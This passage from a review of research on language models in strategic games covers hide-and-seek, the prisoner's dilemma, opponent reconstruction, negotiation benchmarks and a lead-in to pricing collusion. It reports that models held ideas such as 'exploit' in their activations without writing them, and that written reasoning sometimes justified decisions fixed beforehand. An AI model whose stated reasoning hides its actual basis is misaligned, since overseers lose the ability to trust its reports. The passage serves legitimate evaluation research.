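With the ordinary prompt, people and GPT-5 both had an average payoff of about 27, and influence play fitted both best. Asking for predictions raised Gemini's payoff by 8 points a round, and its choices then fitted the most sophisticated rule, but its predictions were worse than guessing. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek also improved, and less repetitive play probably explains much of their improvement. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 had shirked in 95% of rounds and DeepSeek in 99%, which an employer that learns can easily punish.

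The best-fitting rule may also describe a player badly. With the ordinary prompt, the rule that best fitted DeepSeek's play was learning from rewards. But when Sohail and colleagues simulated players using the fitted rule, the simulated players worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%. The influence play rule reproduced GPT-5's payoff and how often it worked, but not how often it switched.

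### GPT-5 and people against three depths

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of depth 0, 1 and 2, with 40 rounds against each. These depths don't match those of Xie and colleagues. In the model that Sohail and colleagues use, a depth-0 player only tends to repeat its own past move frequencies, and depth 1 is the lowest depth at which a player predicts its opponent. The depth-1 rock-paper-scissors program is therefore closer to the depth-0 hide-and-seek program.

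GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek at every depth. Its average score rose by 0.06 points per round with each extra level, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to predict first reduced its decline to 0.12 but didn't significantly change its overall score.

Sohail and colleagues used a model called CHASE to estimate which depth each player was responding to. CHASE updates a player's presumed belief about the opponent's depth after every round. The correct response is to reason one level deeper than the opponent. By this measure, GPT-5 adapted to all three programs. People and DeepSeek adapted clearly to the depth-0 program, partly to the depth-1 program, and not to the depth-2 program.

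This is better evidence of opponent modelling than the score alone, but it depends on CHASE describing the player reasonably well. A different model of recursive reasoning fitted GPT-5's choices better once Sohail and colleagues allowed for CHASE's greater complexity. They also left out the 45% of rounds in which CHASE didn't assign more than half the probability to any one depth. Players who adapted correctly more often didn't score significantly higher within any group.

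Memory complicates the comparison with people, because the language models saw the last ten rounds and people had no written log. People also believed that they were playing another person, which can change how they play. In the study by Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, non-autistic adults lost to hide-and-seek programs of depth 1 and 2 when the experimenters presented the game as a pair of slot machines, but did not lose to the same programs when they thought they had a human opponent.

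GPT-5's success and GPT-5.4's poor belief reports are compatible, because Sohail and colleagues inferred beliefs from choices that only had to be good enough to win, while Xie and colleagues asked for exact probabilities. The games and prompts also differed. Testing one model both ways in the same matches would show whether it can respond to an opponent's depth without being able to report the opponent's belief.

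Xie and colleagues recommend games in which a correct belief and a simple habit lead to different actions. In the three-round log in the earlier table, for example, the program hides behind the wall all three times, so an agent that goes wherever the program has hidden most often will look there again. That choice is right against depth 0 but wrong against depth 1, so an agent has to tell the two programs apart to do well against both.

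## Reading an agent's beliefs about five fixed opponents

Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for one belief per decision. A model that reasons in writing may favour several answers in turn before it chooses a move, and a single question misses these changes. In their study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Tirapongprasert and colleagues therefore measured the model's answers after every sentence of its reasoning.

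The tested agent, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter open model from 2025, played 50 games against each of ALLC, ALLD, RANDOM, TFT and GRIM, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt didn't include this. It showed only the ten most recent rounds and gave the chance of the game continuing after each round as 70%. At that rate only one game in about 31,000 would reach round 30, so the stated chance was misleading. This doesn't change which action is best, because a longer game only strengthens the case for cooperating with TFT and GRIM.

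### Questions after every sentence

The experimenters cut each finished piece of reasoning into sentences. At each break, they took the text up to that point, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and appended a question. One question asked whether to cooperate or defect, and the other asked which of the five types the opponent was, with a letter for each type. The game continued from the original reasoning, so the questions couldn't affect the moves.

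A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the experimenters could measure the agent's beliefs without needing a written answer. They read the probabilities of the five answer letters and rescaled them to add up to 100%. Suppose the letter for ALLC has a probability of 30%, the other four letters share 20%, and all other words share the remaining 50%. The recorded belief in ALLC is then 30/50, or 60%.

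### Exploiting ALLC from round 8

In one sample game against ALLC, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected from round 8 to the end. It scored 136 of a possible 150 points, while steady cooperation would have scored 90.

The model can't have identified ALLC before it first defected in round 8, because the log then contained only mutual cooperation, which TFT and GRIM would also have produced. The first real evidence was ALLC's cooperation in round 9, after the model's defection. Both players moved at the same time, so the model couldn't see that cooperation until round 10. Its first two defections were therefore a test or a gamble, and only the later ones could have been based on knowing the opponent.

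Tirapongprasert and colleagues trace the model's reasoning in round 14 of a game against ALLC. The model repeated the prompt for ten sentences, and its answers favoured cooperation. In the eleventh sentence it wrote that the opponent had cooperated in "almost all rounds", and its belief that the opponent was ALLC began to rise. That belief fluctuated as the model reread the log several times, then settled around sentence 34, which read "So regardless of my choice, the opponent has always Cooperated." About five sentences later, the probability of defection rose sharply and stayed high.

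### Deleting one sentence at a time

A sentence may come just before a change in belief without causing it. To look for causes, the experimenters deleted one sentence from the finished reasoning and recalculated the model's probabilities for every later word. They compared the new probabilities with the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. If two possible words have probabilities of 90% and 10% before the deletion and 50% each after it, the divergence is 0.37.

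Deleting a sentence usually affects the next few sentences most. The experimenters therefore divided each effect by the average effect at the same distance, and counted two sentences as linked when the ratio was at least 8. In round 14, deleting the eleventh sentence changed the predictions for the later sentences in which the belief settled. Across all games, the links showed three main steps before a decision: reviewing the log, forming and checking a hypothesis about the opponent, and calculating payoffs.

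The method keeps the later sentences as they were, so it measures how much less expected they become, not what the model would have written instead. It can also miss a sentence that matters. If the model reads the log twice and reaches the same conclusion, deleting one reading may change little because the other remains.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related method, which blocks later words from drawing on a chosen sentence. They compared it with a more direct test on the same model, in which the model rewrote its reasoning from that sentence onwards 100 times and they observed what changed. Across 20 solutions to mathematics problems, the two measures of sentences' effects on one another had an average correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The measures partly capture different things, since rewriting also includes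 indirect effects. Links found by deletion are therefore useful clues about the reasoning, but weak evidence of its full causal structure.

### What reasoning changed

The table compares the model's answers before any reasoning with its answers at the end. The last two columns give the average probability of the best action.

| Opponent | Identified before | Identified after | Best action before | Best action after |
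|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| ALLD | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| RANDOM | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| GRIM | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| TFT | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Before reasoning, the model gave cooperation a probability of about 70% against ALLC, ALLD, RANDOM and TFT alike. It did well against TFT at first because this general preference happened to suit that opponent. After reasoning, the model leaned towards defection against all of them, and its play appears to get worse against TFT and better against the other four opponents.

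A player that always defects would choose the best action every time against ALLC, ALLD and RANDOM, and would also do well on this measure against GRIM. The model's average probability of defecting against GRIM rose from 63% in the first ten rounds to 93% in the last ten, so the 88% in the table must count defection as correct once GRIM has begun to retaliate. By that standard, a player that always defects is right in 29 of 30 rounds against GRIM, even though it scores only 34 points and would score 90 by always cooperating.

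The same leaning towards defection can explain how the model played well against RANDOM while rarely identifying it. Failing to identify RANDOM is still an error, because ten moves chosen by coin toss rarely fit any of the other four rules. The model's average belief in RANDOM reached only 39% in the last ten rounds.

TFT is the only opponent in the set against which habitual defection lowers the model's payoff throughout. The model cooperated more with TFT (35%) than with the three stateless opponents (6% to 17%), and more when it had identified TFT correctly. This fits the claim that belief shapes action, but the log could also explain both the belief and the action. A run of mutual cooperation makes TFT more plausible and also makes further cooperation more likely. Xie and colleagues' method of putting a belief into the prompt, while keeping the log the same, would separate these explanations.

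### Belief before action

The belief usually stopped changing well before the action did. It settled at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning for ALLD, 40% for ALLC, 67% for RANDOM, 82% for GRIM and 88% for TFT. The action settled at a median of 98% of the way through.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether changes in the belief helped predict later changes in the action, and the reverse. Belief was the better predictor for every opponent. Its advantage was largest for ALLC and ALLD, which the model identified most reliably, and smallest for GRIM.

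The prompt may partly explain this order, since it asked the model to consider the opponent's probable move and then the model's own best long-run action. A model that follows the instruction in sequence will discuss the opponent first, whether or not that discussion determines its move. Reversing the two halves of the instruction would be a simple check.

Other studies have found that models often settle on an answer early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that several families of reasoning models typically reached a stable answer well before their reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that models have the answer to easy questions almost from the start but need their reasoning for harder ones.

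In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a software tool. They made these predictions from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Altering the activations changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

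Tirapongprasert and colleagues' answer probabilities might not reveal an early decision of this kind. The large shift from cooperation to defection is still good evidence that reasoning affected the model's moves. The 98% figure is weaker evidence, because a small late fluctuation in a probability can delay the point at which it counts as settled.

### Right answers that the model gave up

The model ended about half of the 1,500 rounds against TFT by identifying the wrong opponent. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had correctly identified TFT earlier. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the model commits too early to a wrong belief and rarely recovers.

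In one example from round 10, the model's belief that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat (TFT) twice jumped close to 100% and fell back. It was close to 100% again from around sentence 50 until sentence 67, when the model revisited one of its own earlier defections. By sentence 75 the belief had almost vanished, and the probability of defection was rising.

That was a mistake. The agent could see all nine earlier rounds, and the opponent had played TFT in all of them, so no move was evidence against TFT. A Bayesian player who starts with the five types equally likely must give TFT at least a 20% chance here.

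The overall figure of 94.6% is harder to interpret. The model already named TFT in 49% of rounds before it began to reason, so some of the right answers were probably first guesses. A model that keeps changing its answer is also likely to name the right one at some point by chance. Thirteen independent random picks from five options would include the right one 94.5% of the time, and the reasoning in the example had more than 75 sentences. The model's successive answers aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't describe them exactly, but it shows that the figure needs a comparison, such as how often the model named each wrong answer at some point in the same rounds.

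Looking only at rounds that ended wrong also leaves out the rounds where reasoning corrected a mistake. Accuracy against TFT was 49% before reasoning and 51% after, so reasoning must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

### When a wrong belief is a fair one

The model got worse at identifying TFT as the games went on. Its average belief that the opponent was TFT fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. When the model defects, TFT defects in return. As mutual defections accumulate in the log, the model increasingly mistakes TFT for ALLD and defects again.

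The ten-round log makes this confusion partly reasonable, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge. If the model defects from the start, TFT's opening cooperation, which rules out ALLD, stays visible through round 11. From round 12 the log shows only mutual defection, which fits ALLD, TFT and GRIM equally well. If all the types were equally likely at first, each of these three has a probability of about one third, so the model can reasonably guess ALLD but shouldn't be certain of it.

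Even with this fair belief, the model should try cooperating. If the game has a 70% chance of continuing after each round, defecting to the end earns an average of 3.3 points against any of the three opponents. Cooperating once, and continuing only if the opponent cooperates in return, earns 7 against TFT and 2.3 against each of the others, for an average of 3.9. So when the model is wrong to defect, its belief about the opponent may still be reasonable.

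A better score would compare each belief with the probabilities a Bayesian player would reach from the same visible log. Showing the complete log would help too, but it would not distinguish TFT from GRIM if the model never cooperated after its first defection.

### Beliefs that the question may create

The game prompt didn't list the five types, but the question about the opponent did. A model that had inferred only that the other player "usually cooperates" had to choose a named rule. The rescaling makes this worse, because the probabilities of the five letters always add up to 100%, even if the model gives most of its probability to other words. Adding a "can't tell yet" option would show how often the choice was forced.

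The letters can affect the answer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, models chose between actions labelled A and B against opponents with a fixed strategy. They often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. When the experimenters changed the labels, the models still preferred the same letter. Changing which letter stands for which opponent would reveal any similar preference in the belief question.

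The same experiments suggest that a model's answer to a direct question can also understate what it has worked out. The experimenters trained simple linear predictors, called probes, to recover facts about the game from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best reply to the beliefs the probes recovered would have earned more than the models' own play.

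But a probe may recover information that the model doesn't use. The experimenters tested this by shifting the activations towards a different belief about the opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The recovered beliefs therefore influenced the moves somewhat, but not reliably.

### Words in the activations

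Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method called the Jacobian lens to look for ideas the model had not stated. The method estimates how each layer's activations affect the model's eventual output, and uses this to translate the activations into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce. In round 17 of a game against TFT, "exploit" appeared in these lists 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote it.

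They divided each round's reasoning into 40 parts and searched the top 20 words at every position for seven families of related words. Words such as "vulnerable" and "sucker" often appeared in these lists, but in 97% of the rounds where they did, the model never wrote any of them. Words about exploitation appeared in 14% of the parts against ALLD, 23% against ALLC and 25% against RANDOM. The lower rate against ALLD fits the game, since an opponent that always defects can't be exploited.

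Words about punishment matched the opponents' behaviour less closely. They were more common against TFT (70%) and GRIM (68%), which retaliate, than against ALLC (59%) and ALLD (56%), which don't. But they were most common against RANDOM (74%), which doesn't retaliate either. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest that RANDOM's unpredictability prompts thoughts of punishment. Their lists show which words are associated with the activations, but the researchers didn't remove these ideas from the activations to see whether the moves changed. They propose that experiment as a next step and note that testing one model of moderate size can't show the behaviour of much larger models.

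### Reconstructing an opponent's program

Asking a model to write its opponent's rule as a working program is a more demanding test of whether it understands that opponent. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026) did this with 75 hidden programs from five games, including poker and the grid game BattleSnake. Language models had written the programs for earlier tournaments, and some were more than 400 lines long.

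In each of five rounds, the tested model receives records of the hidden program playing 20 opponents and then revises its reconstruction. It can also write up to five opponents of its own to see how the hidden program responds. This reverses the roles in a fixed-strategy probe, because the language model designs the scripted opponents.

Rahmani and colleagues run the reconstruction on situations from games it hasn't seen and measure the distance between its actions and the hidden program's. The distance is 0 for identical actions and at most 1. In poker, betting 90 chips when the hidden program bets 100 counts as a smaller error than folding. The main score is the percentage by which the reconstruction's distance is lower than a simple starter program's. If the starter program's distance is 0.50 and the reconstruction's is 0.14, the score is 72%.

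Twelve models scored between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5), based on each model's best attempt from the five rounds. The last attempt was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the hidden programs, depending on the model, so scores based on the last attempt would be lower.

To measure the value of active testing, Rahmani and colleagues ran four models with and without the option of writing opponents. The table shows the average remaining distance, so lower is better.

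| Model | Observation only | With its own test opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Testing reduced the distance by only 0.013 on average. Rahmani and colleagues count an improvement in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but their averages show a worse result in five. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved most, by 0.052. Part of that may be luck, because its poker results without testing varied so much that one failed program out of 15 could account for most of its improvement in that game.

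Some models wrote better tests than others. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that games would last longer and put the hidden program in more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Some models also wasted tests on code that didn't run.

Testing may still be important in the prisoner's dilemma, despite the small average gain. The records in *RevengeBench* already show the hidden program against 20 different opponents each round, which gives the model much of the variety that its own tests would add. An agent that sees ten rounds of mutual defection has no such variety, and it can find out whether it is facing TFT or ALLD only by cooperating.

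Different programs can also behave almost identically in the games a model observes, so a good reconstruction may not contain the original rule, but it can still be useful. In a separate test with five models and four of the games, Rahmani and colleagues asked each model to write a program to beat a hidden program. All five models won more often when given the reconstructed code than when given only the rules of the game, and most often when given the original code.

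## Negotiating with a simulated counterpart whose limits are known

Most tests of language models as negotiators pair two models and report how often they reach a deal and at what price. A low price may reflect either a skilled buyer or a weak seller. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one negotiator with a program. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the tested agent reads and writes ordinary messages, but fixed formulas set its counterpart's prices.

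### How the program bargains

The agent buys or sells a single item, and the program takes the other role. They exchange offers for up to ten rounds, within a public price range 100 points wide. Each side has a reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. The agent is given only its own. At the start of each episode, the software draws three hidden settings for the program: its reservation price, its urgency (from 0 to 1) and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

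When the program is the seller, it opens above its reservation price by a partly random amount, so its first price doesn't reveal its limit. Each later price closes a fraction of the remaining distance to that limit. The fraction is 0.12 plus 0.28 times the seller's urgency, minus a penalty that grows with the agent's recent concessions. It is 0.10 higher for a conciliatory seller and 0.10 lower for an aggressive one. A neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 therefore closes 26% of the distance per round if the agent makes no concessions. The program adds random noise but never raises its price or goes below its limit.

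Before naming a new price, the program decides whether to accept the agent's offer. It always refuses an offer beyond its limit. It is more likely to accept an offer within the limit when the offer is better, the deadline is closer, or urgency is higher. From round five onwards, the program may also walk away, but only from an offer beyond its limit. In round five, it has a 5% chance of walking away from an offer 5 points beyond the limit and a 50% chance of walking away from one 15 points beyond it.

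The program first chooses its action and price. It then draws a tone and a posture, such as friendly and ready to concede, and GPT-5.2 writes a message to match. These cues can reveal the program's stance but can't change the price. The agent's own messages don't enter the price and acceptance formulas either, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can read language and bargain over price, but not whether it can persuade.

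### One negotiation in numbers

Suppose the agent is a buyer with a limit of 62 and the program is a seller with a limit of 38. Any price from 38 to 62 is acceptable to both. This zone of possible agreement is 24 points wide, close to the benchmark's median of about 25. The agent's surplus share is the percentage of the zone that it keeps. A price of 50 gives the agent 12 of the 24 points, or 50%, a price of 44 gives it 75%, and no deal gives it 0%.

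If a neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 opens at 64 and the buyer doesn't change its offer, the seller's next four prices are about 57, 52, 49 and 46. By round ten, its price is just under 40. Delay itself carries no penalty, so the buyer gains much more by waiting. It gets 20% of the surplus if it accepts in round two, 68% in round five and 93% in round ten, provided the seller hasn't walked away.

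Zhang and colleagues compare the language models with three baseline players that close 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. If the 10% player opens at 20, its next offers are 24.2, 28.0 and 31.4. Its earnings also depend on which of the seller's prices it accepts. The table shows the average surplus share under two acceptance rules, for buyers who open at 20 and a seller whose prices have no noise.

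| Concession per offer | Accepts any price within its limit | Accepts only a price at or below its own next offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | No deal |
| 10% | 20% | 85% |
| 30% | 20% | 72% |

With the first rule, all three buyers accept the seller's second price, so their concession rates don't matter. With the second rule, the 10% buyer waits until round seven or eight and gets a much better price, while the 1% buyer never comes close enough to agree.

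### Six families of counterpart

The benchmark has six versions of the program, which Zhang and colleagues call families. All six use the same formulas with different settings, and the agent isn't told which one it faces. The first four combine two kinds of pricing with two kinds of message.

| Family | Pricing | Messages | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Depends mostly on the hidden type | Reveal stance | Using both prices and words to infer the type |
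| Taciturn | Same as Candid | Neutral | Inferring the type from prices alone |
| Expressive | Reacts more to the agent's concessions | Reveal stance | Separating the type from reactions to the agent |
| Strategic | Same as Expressive | Neutral | Doing the same without help from words |
| Stochastic | Very noisy | Weakly related to stance | Not reading too much into noise |
| Adversarial | Punishes fast concessions; 80% of sellers or buyers are aggressive | Always tense and pressing | Withstanding pressure |

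The table's comparisons between families mix two effects, because Expressive and Strategic programs react more strongly than Candid and Taciturn ones and also have noisier prices. The noise helps the agent because a program can't reverse a concession, so this rule cancels a random rise in a seller's price but lets a random fall stand. If the agent hasn't changed its offer, a neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 and a price 8 points above its limit lowers its next price by an average of 2.1 points in the Candid family, 2.5 in the Expressive family and 3.3 in the Stochastic family.

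Ten of the 13 models earned less from Candid and Taciturn programs than from Expressive and Strategic ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to profit when the hidden type matters more, but faster concessions caused by noise could produce the same pattern. The differences were also small, and every model's confidence interval included zero.

### What 13 models earned

Each agent played 1,800 episodes, 100 for every combination of the six families and three situations. A deal is possible in the first two situations, but in the second the program is more urgent than usual. In the third, the two limits don't overlap. Agents played buyer and seller equally often, and each side opened half of the episodes. Zhang and colleagues used the same random seeds for every agent, so all faced the same limits, stances and urgencies. Models that could reason in writing did so at their highest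 setting.

The table shows nine of the 13 models and the three baselines. All the models except GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for reference, were current in spring 2026. Developers have since released successors to most of them.

| Agent | Surplus share | Deals when possible | Belief error | Episodes with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 99.3% | 0.222 | 0% |
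| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 95.1% | 0.218 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 98.2% | 0.229 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 99.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 99.2% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60% | 98.2% | 0.237 | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60% | 99.1% | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52% | 99.9% | 0.247 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 52.2% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Concedes 30% | 39% | 99.9% | – | 0% |
| Concedes 10% | 29% | 94.5% | – | 0% |
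| Concedes 1% | 27% | 92.2% | – | 0% |

Twelve models beat all three baselines, and GPT-4o-mini lost to all three, mainly because it often failed to reach a deal. When it did reach one, it kept 36% of the surplus, more than the 1% and 10% players kept in theirs. Doubao closed almost every possible deal and would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted deals, but it kept only about half of the surplus.

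The baselines are weak comparisons, however. A player that barely moves could hardly reach a deal in 92% of episodes unless it accepted almost any price within its limit, as in the first column of the earlier example. There, the 10% player with the stricter acceptance rule keeps 85%, more than Claude Opus 4.6's average. One example can't represent the whole benchmark, but a script with a better acceptance rule would be a more demanding comparison.

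Performance also depended on the episode's difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 78% of the surplus in the easiest fifth of Zhang and colleagues' difficulty scale and 45% in the hardest fifth, where bargaining zones were narrow and counterparts were tough. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the largest share in the hardest fifth, at 51%.

When the two sides' limits didn't overlap, the models almost never made a deal. Qwen3.6-Plus did so once in 600 episodes and the other 12 models never did. This is weak evidence that they recognized no deal was possible, because the program never agrees to a price beyond its own limit, so an agent only has to respect its own limit to avoid an impossible deal. It is more informative to measure how often the agent itself ends the talks, which ranged from 6% to 100% of these episodes. Agents that didn't end the talks mostly kept bargaining until time ran out or the program left.

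Serious violations include offering or accepting a price beyond one's own limit, naming a price outside the public range, and attempting a forbidden move. Seven models had none in 1,800 episodes. GLM-5.1, one of the two best models at gaining surplus, had them in 24 episodes. These violations could matter more to a company using it than a slightly better average price.

The belief error averages the errors in the agent's estimates of the program's limit, urgency and stance. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but only a middling surplus share, so better reported beliefs didn't guarantee better bargaining. The scores also need to be compared with a baseline of constant guesses, as the hide-and-seek forecasts did. An agent that always rates the three stances equally likely has a stance error of 0.33. If it also misses the limit by 15% of the price range and the urgency by 0.15, its belief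 error is 0.21, about the same as Grok's. The leading models' errors stayed level or grew over the ten rounds, which suggests they learned little from the program's moves.

Informative messages seemed to lower the models' scores. All 13 models kept less of the surplus against the families whose messages reveal stance than against those with neutral messages. The gap was roughly 1 to 7 percentage points, and for nine models its confidence interval excluded zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages lead agents to concede too much. The agreement among all 13 models is weaker evidence than it appears, because the software drew new stances and opening prices for each family and gave every model the same draws. If those draws made the Candid and Expressive programs slightly tougher, they would have lowered every model's score. The fixed-concession players ignore messages, so comparing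 their scores across the same families would show how much the draws contributed.

### Dividing the gap to the oracle

The benchmark also has an oracle, which knows the counterpart's formulas. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76% of the oracle's score, which puts the oracle's surplus share at about 91%. To find out where the rest of the surplus goes, Zhang and colleagues replayed the episodes with more information in the agent's prompt:

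- In the base condition, the agent has to infer the program's type from its prices and messages.
- In the posterior condition, the agent receives a summary of what a perfect Bayesian observer would believe at that point.
- In the revealed condition, the agent receives the program's true limit, urgency and stance.

Suppose the agent averages 14 points in the base condition, 15 with the posterior and 20 with the type revealed, and the oracle averages 22. The 8-point gap between the base condition and the oracle then consists of 1 point for inference, 5 for remaining uncertainty and 2 for control, meaning the failure to act well on full information. The table gives the shares for four models. Zhang and colleagues report most of them, and the others follow because each row adds up to 100%.

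| Model | Inference | Remaining uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

A negative inference term means that the agent earned less after receiving the correct posterior. GPT-4o-mini apparently couldn't use the posterior, and including it in the prompt made the model play worse. A negative control term means that the agent earned more than the oracle after being told the program's type.

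Zhang and colleagues attribute the seemingly impossible result of beating an oracle to rounding, since their oracle considers only a grid of possible types and prices. Their description of the grid is inconsistent. They say the possible limits are 50 points apart, which would give about three in a 100-point range, but they also report about 300 types, which implies about 20 limits.

An agent in the revealed condition also has information that the oracle lacks, because the oracle never learns the program's type and has to act on the posterior. A buyer who knows that the seller's limit is 38 can offer 38 in every round. A neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 accepts this offer with 30% probability in the first round and 62% in the last. Over ten rounds, the buyer gets a deal more than 99% of the time and keeps the entire surplus.

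An agent in the posterior condition has nearly the same information about the program's type as the oracle, but the oracle earns much more. The difference is the sum of the last two columns, which is 99% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 82% for Grok 4.20. Most of it must come from how well the agent and the oracle turn the same beliefs into offers. This reading of the terms differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, who describe both models as limited by uncertainty. The oracle also has the advantage of knowing the program's formulas, so an experimenter could add a condition in which the agent receives both the posterior and the formulas.

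*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery time and warranty. In some conditions, the prompt ranked the other side's priorities. When only the seller had this list, the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off than when neither had it, across 100 negotiations per condition. In their reasoning, informed agents identified the other side's priorities early, but they tended to accommodate them without getting enough in return. Final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on what either side valued.

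In hide-and-seek, by contrast, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose well when given its opponent's true belief. The belief in that game leads directly to one of two actions, whereas a negotiating agent that knows the other side's limit still has to plan a series of offers and decide when to stop.

### Optimal against this program

The oracle's strategy is the best one against these formulas, but people may bargain differently. A human seller might well refuse a price that leaves no profit, and might become less willing to deal with a buyer who repeats it ten times. An agent that offers a fair price loses points in TERMS-Bench but might close more deals with people. Calling its lower score a control failure assumes that the agent should have planned for the program's reactions.

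Zhang and colleagues accept that the oracle is relative to the simulator and don't claim that it shows the best way to negotiate with people. They wanted a setting simple enough to trace failures to their causes, and they took its features, such as deadlines, opening offers and concession patterns, from research on bargaining. They name studies with people as an important next step. These points answer the objection if the scores are used only to compare how agents handle a known opponent, but they leave open whether behavior that is a weakness against this opponent would also be a weakness elsewhere.

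A second version of the benchmark takes prices and descriptions from 831 Amazon products. Eleven models ranked in much the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first with 71% of the surplus, and GPT-4o-mini stayed last with 9%. The ranking therefore held when the prices changed, but the program used the same formulas in both versions, so the result doesn't show how the models would do against a different kind of counterpart. A third version adds costs and resale values. In that version, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the available profit and the best fixed-concession player missed 50%.

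### Negotiators with rivals

In TERMS-Bench, an agent has only one possible partner and no competitors. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) adds more partners and competitors in a simulated freight market. Shippers negotiate delivery prices with several carriers at once, with six turns for each side. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, favouring cheap carriers and high-paying shippers. An agent can therefore agree on an excellent price and still earn nothing because a rival offered the other side a better one.

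Nine negotiating programs played on both sides of the market. Two follow hand-written concession rules, and the rest search ahead, calculate expected values, imitate stronger players or use policies trained by reinforcement learning. None of them learns during the tournament, so each is a fixed opponent in the same sense as a script. But as in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, a program's result depends on the other participants.

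One learned program shows the danger of training against a single isolated counterpart. It beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, it found a partner in 16% of negotiations, down from 62%. A second version, trained among rivals, found a partner more than 91% of the time in every condition. It still earned less than all eight rival shippers in two of the three conditions, which de Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between its inputs in training and in the tournament.

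The same study tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They lost to the two strongest programs by a statistically significant margin in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of the 12 participants on the shippers' side, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a partner only 2.5% of the time because it ran on a single-GPU computer and its replies exceeded the 90-second limit, so its low rate reflects the hardware more than its bargaining ability.

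These losses are consistent with the success of 12 models against the fixed-concession players in TERMS-Bench, because the freight study used smaller models and much stronger programs, including one that chooses its offers by maximising their expected value. The study shows that a strategy that works well against one isolated counterpart can fail once other sellers compete for the same customer. It has no oracle, so it can't show how much of a model's shortfall comes from poor inference rather than poor offers.

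## Price cuts and scripted rivals in tests for collusion

Sellers who compete for the same customers face a problem much like the prisoner's dilemma, and most experiments on automated pricing study it in the same simulated market. Two sellers of similar products set their prices simultaneously each period. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and a seller that charges less than its rival wins some but not all of the rival's customers. The table shows the profits per period with 100 potential customers.

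| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The competitive price, 1.47, is the equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what one owner of both firms would charge. If both sellers charge 1.92, A's most profitable cut is to 1.66, which earns it about 7 more in that period. If B's response brings both prices down to 1.47 for even one period, A loses about 11, more than it gained. If B does not respond, A should keep undercutting.

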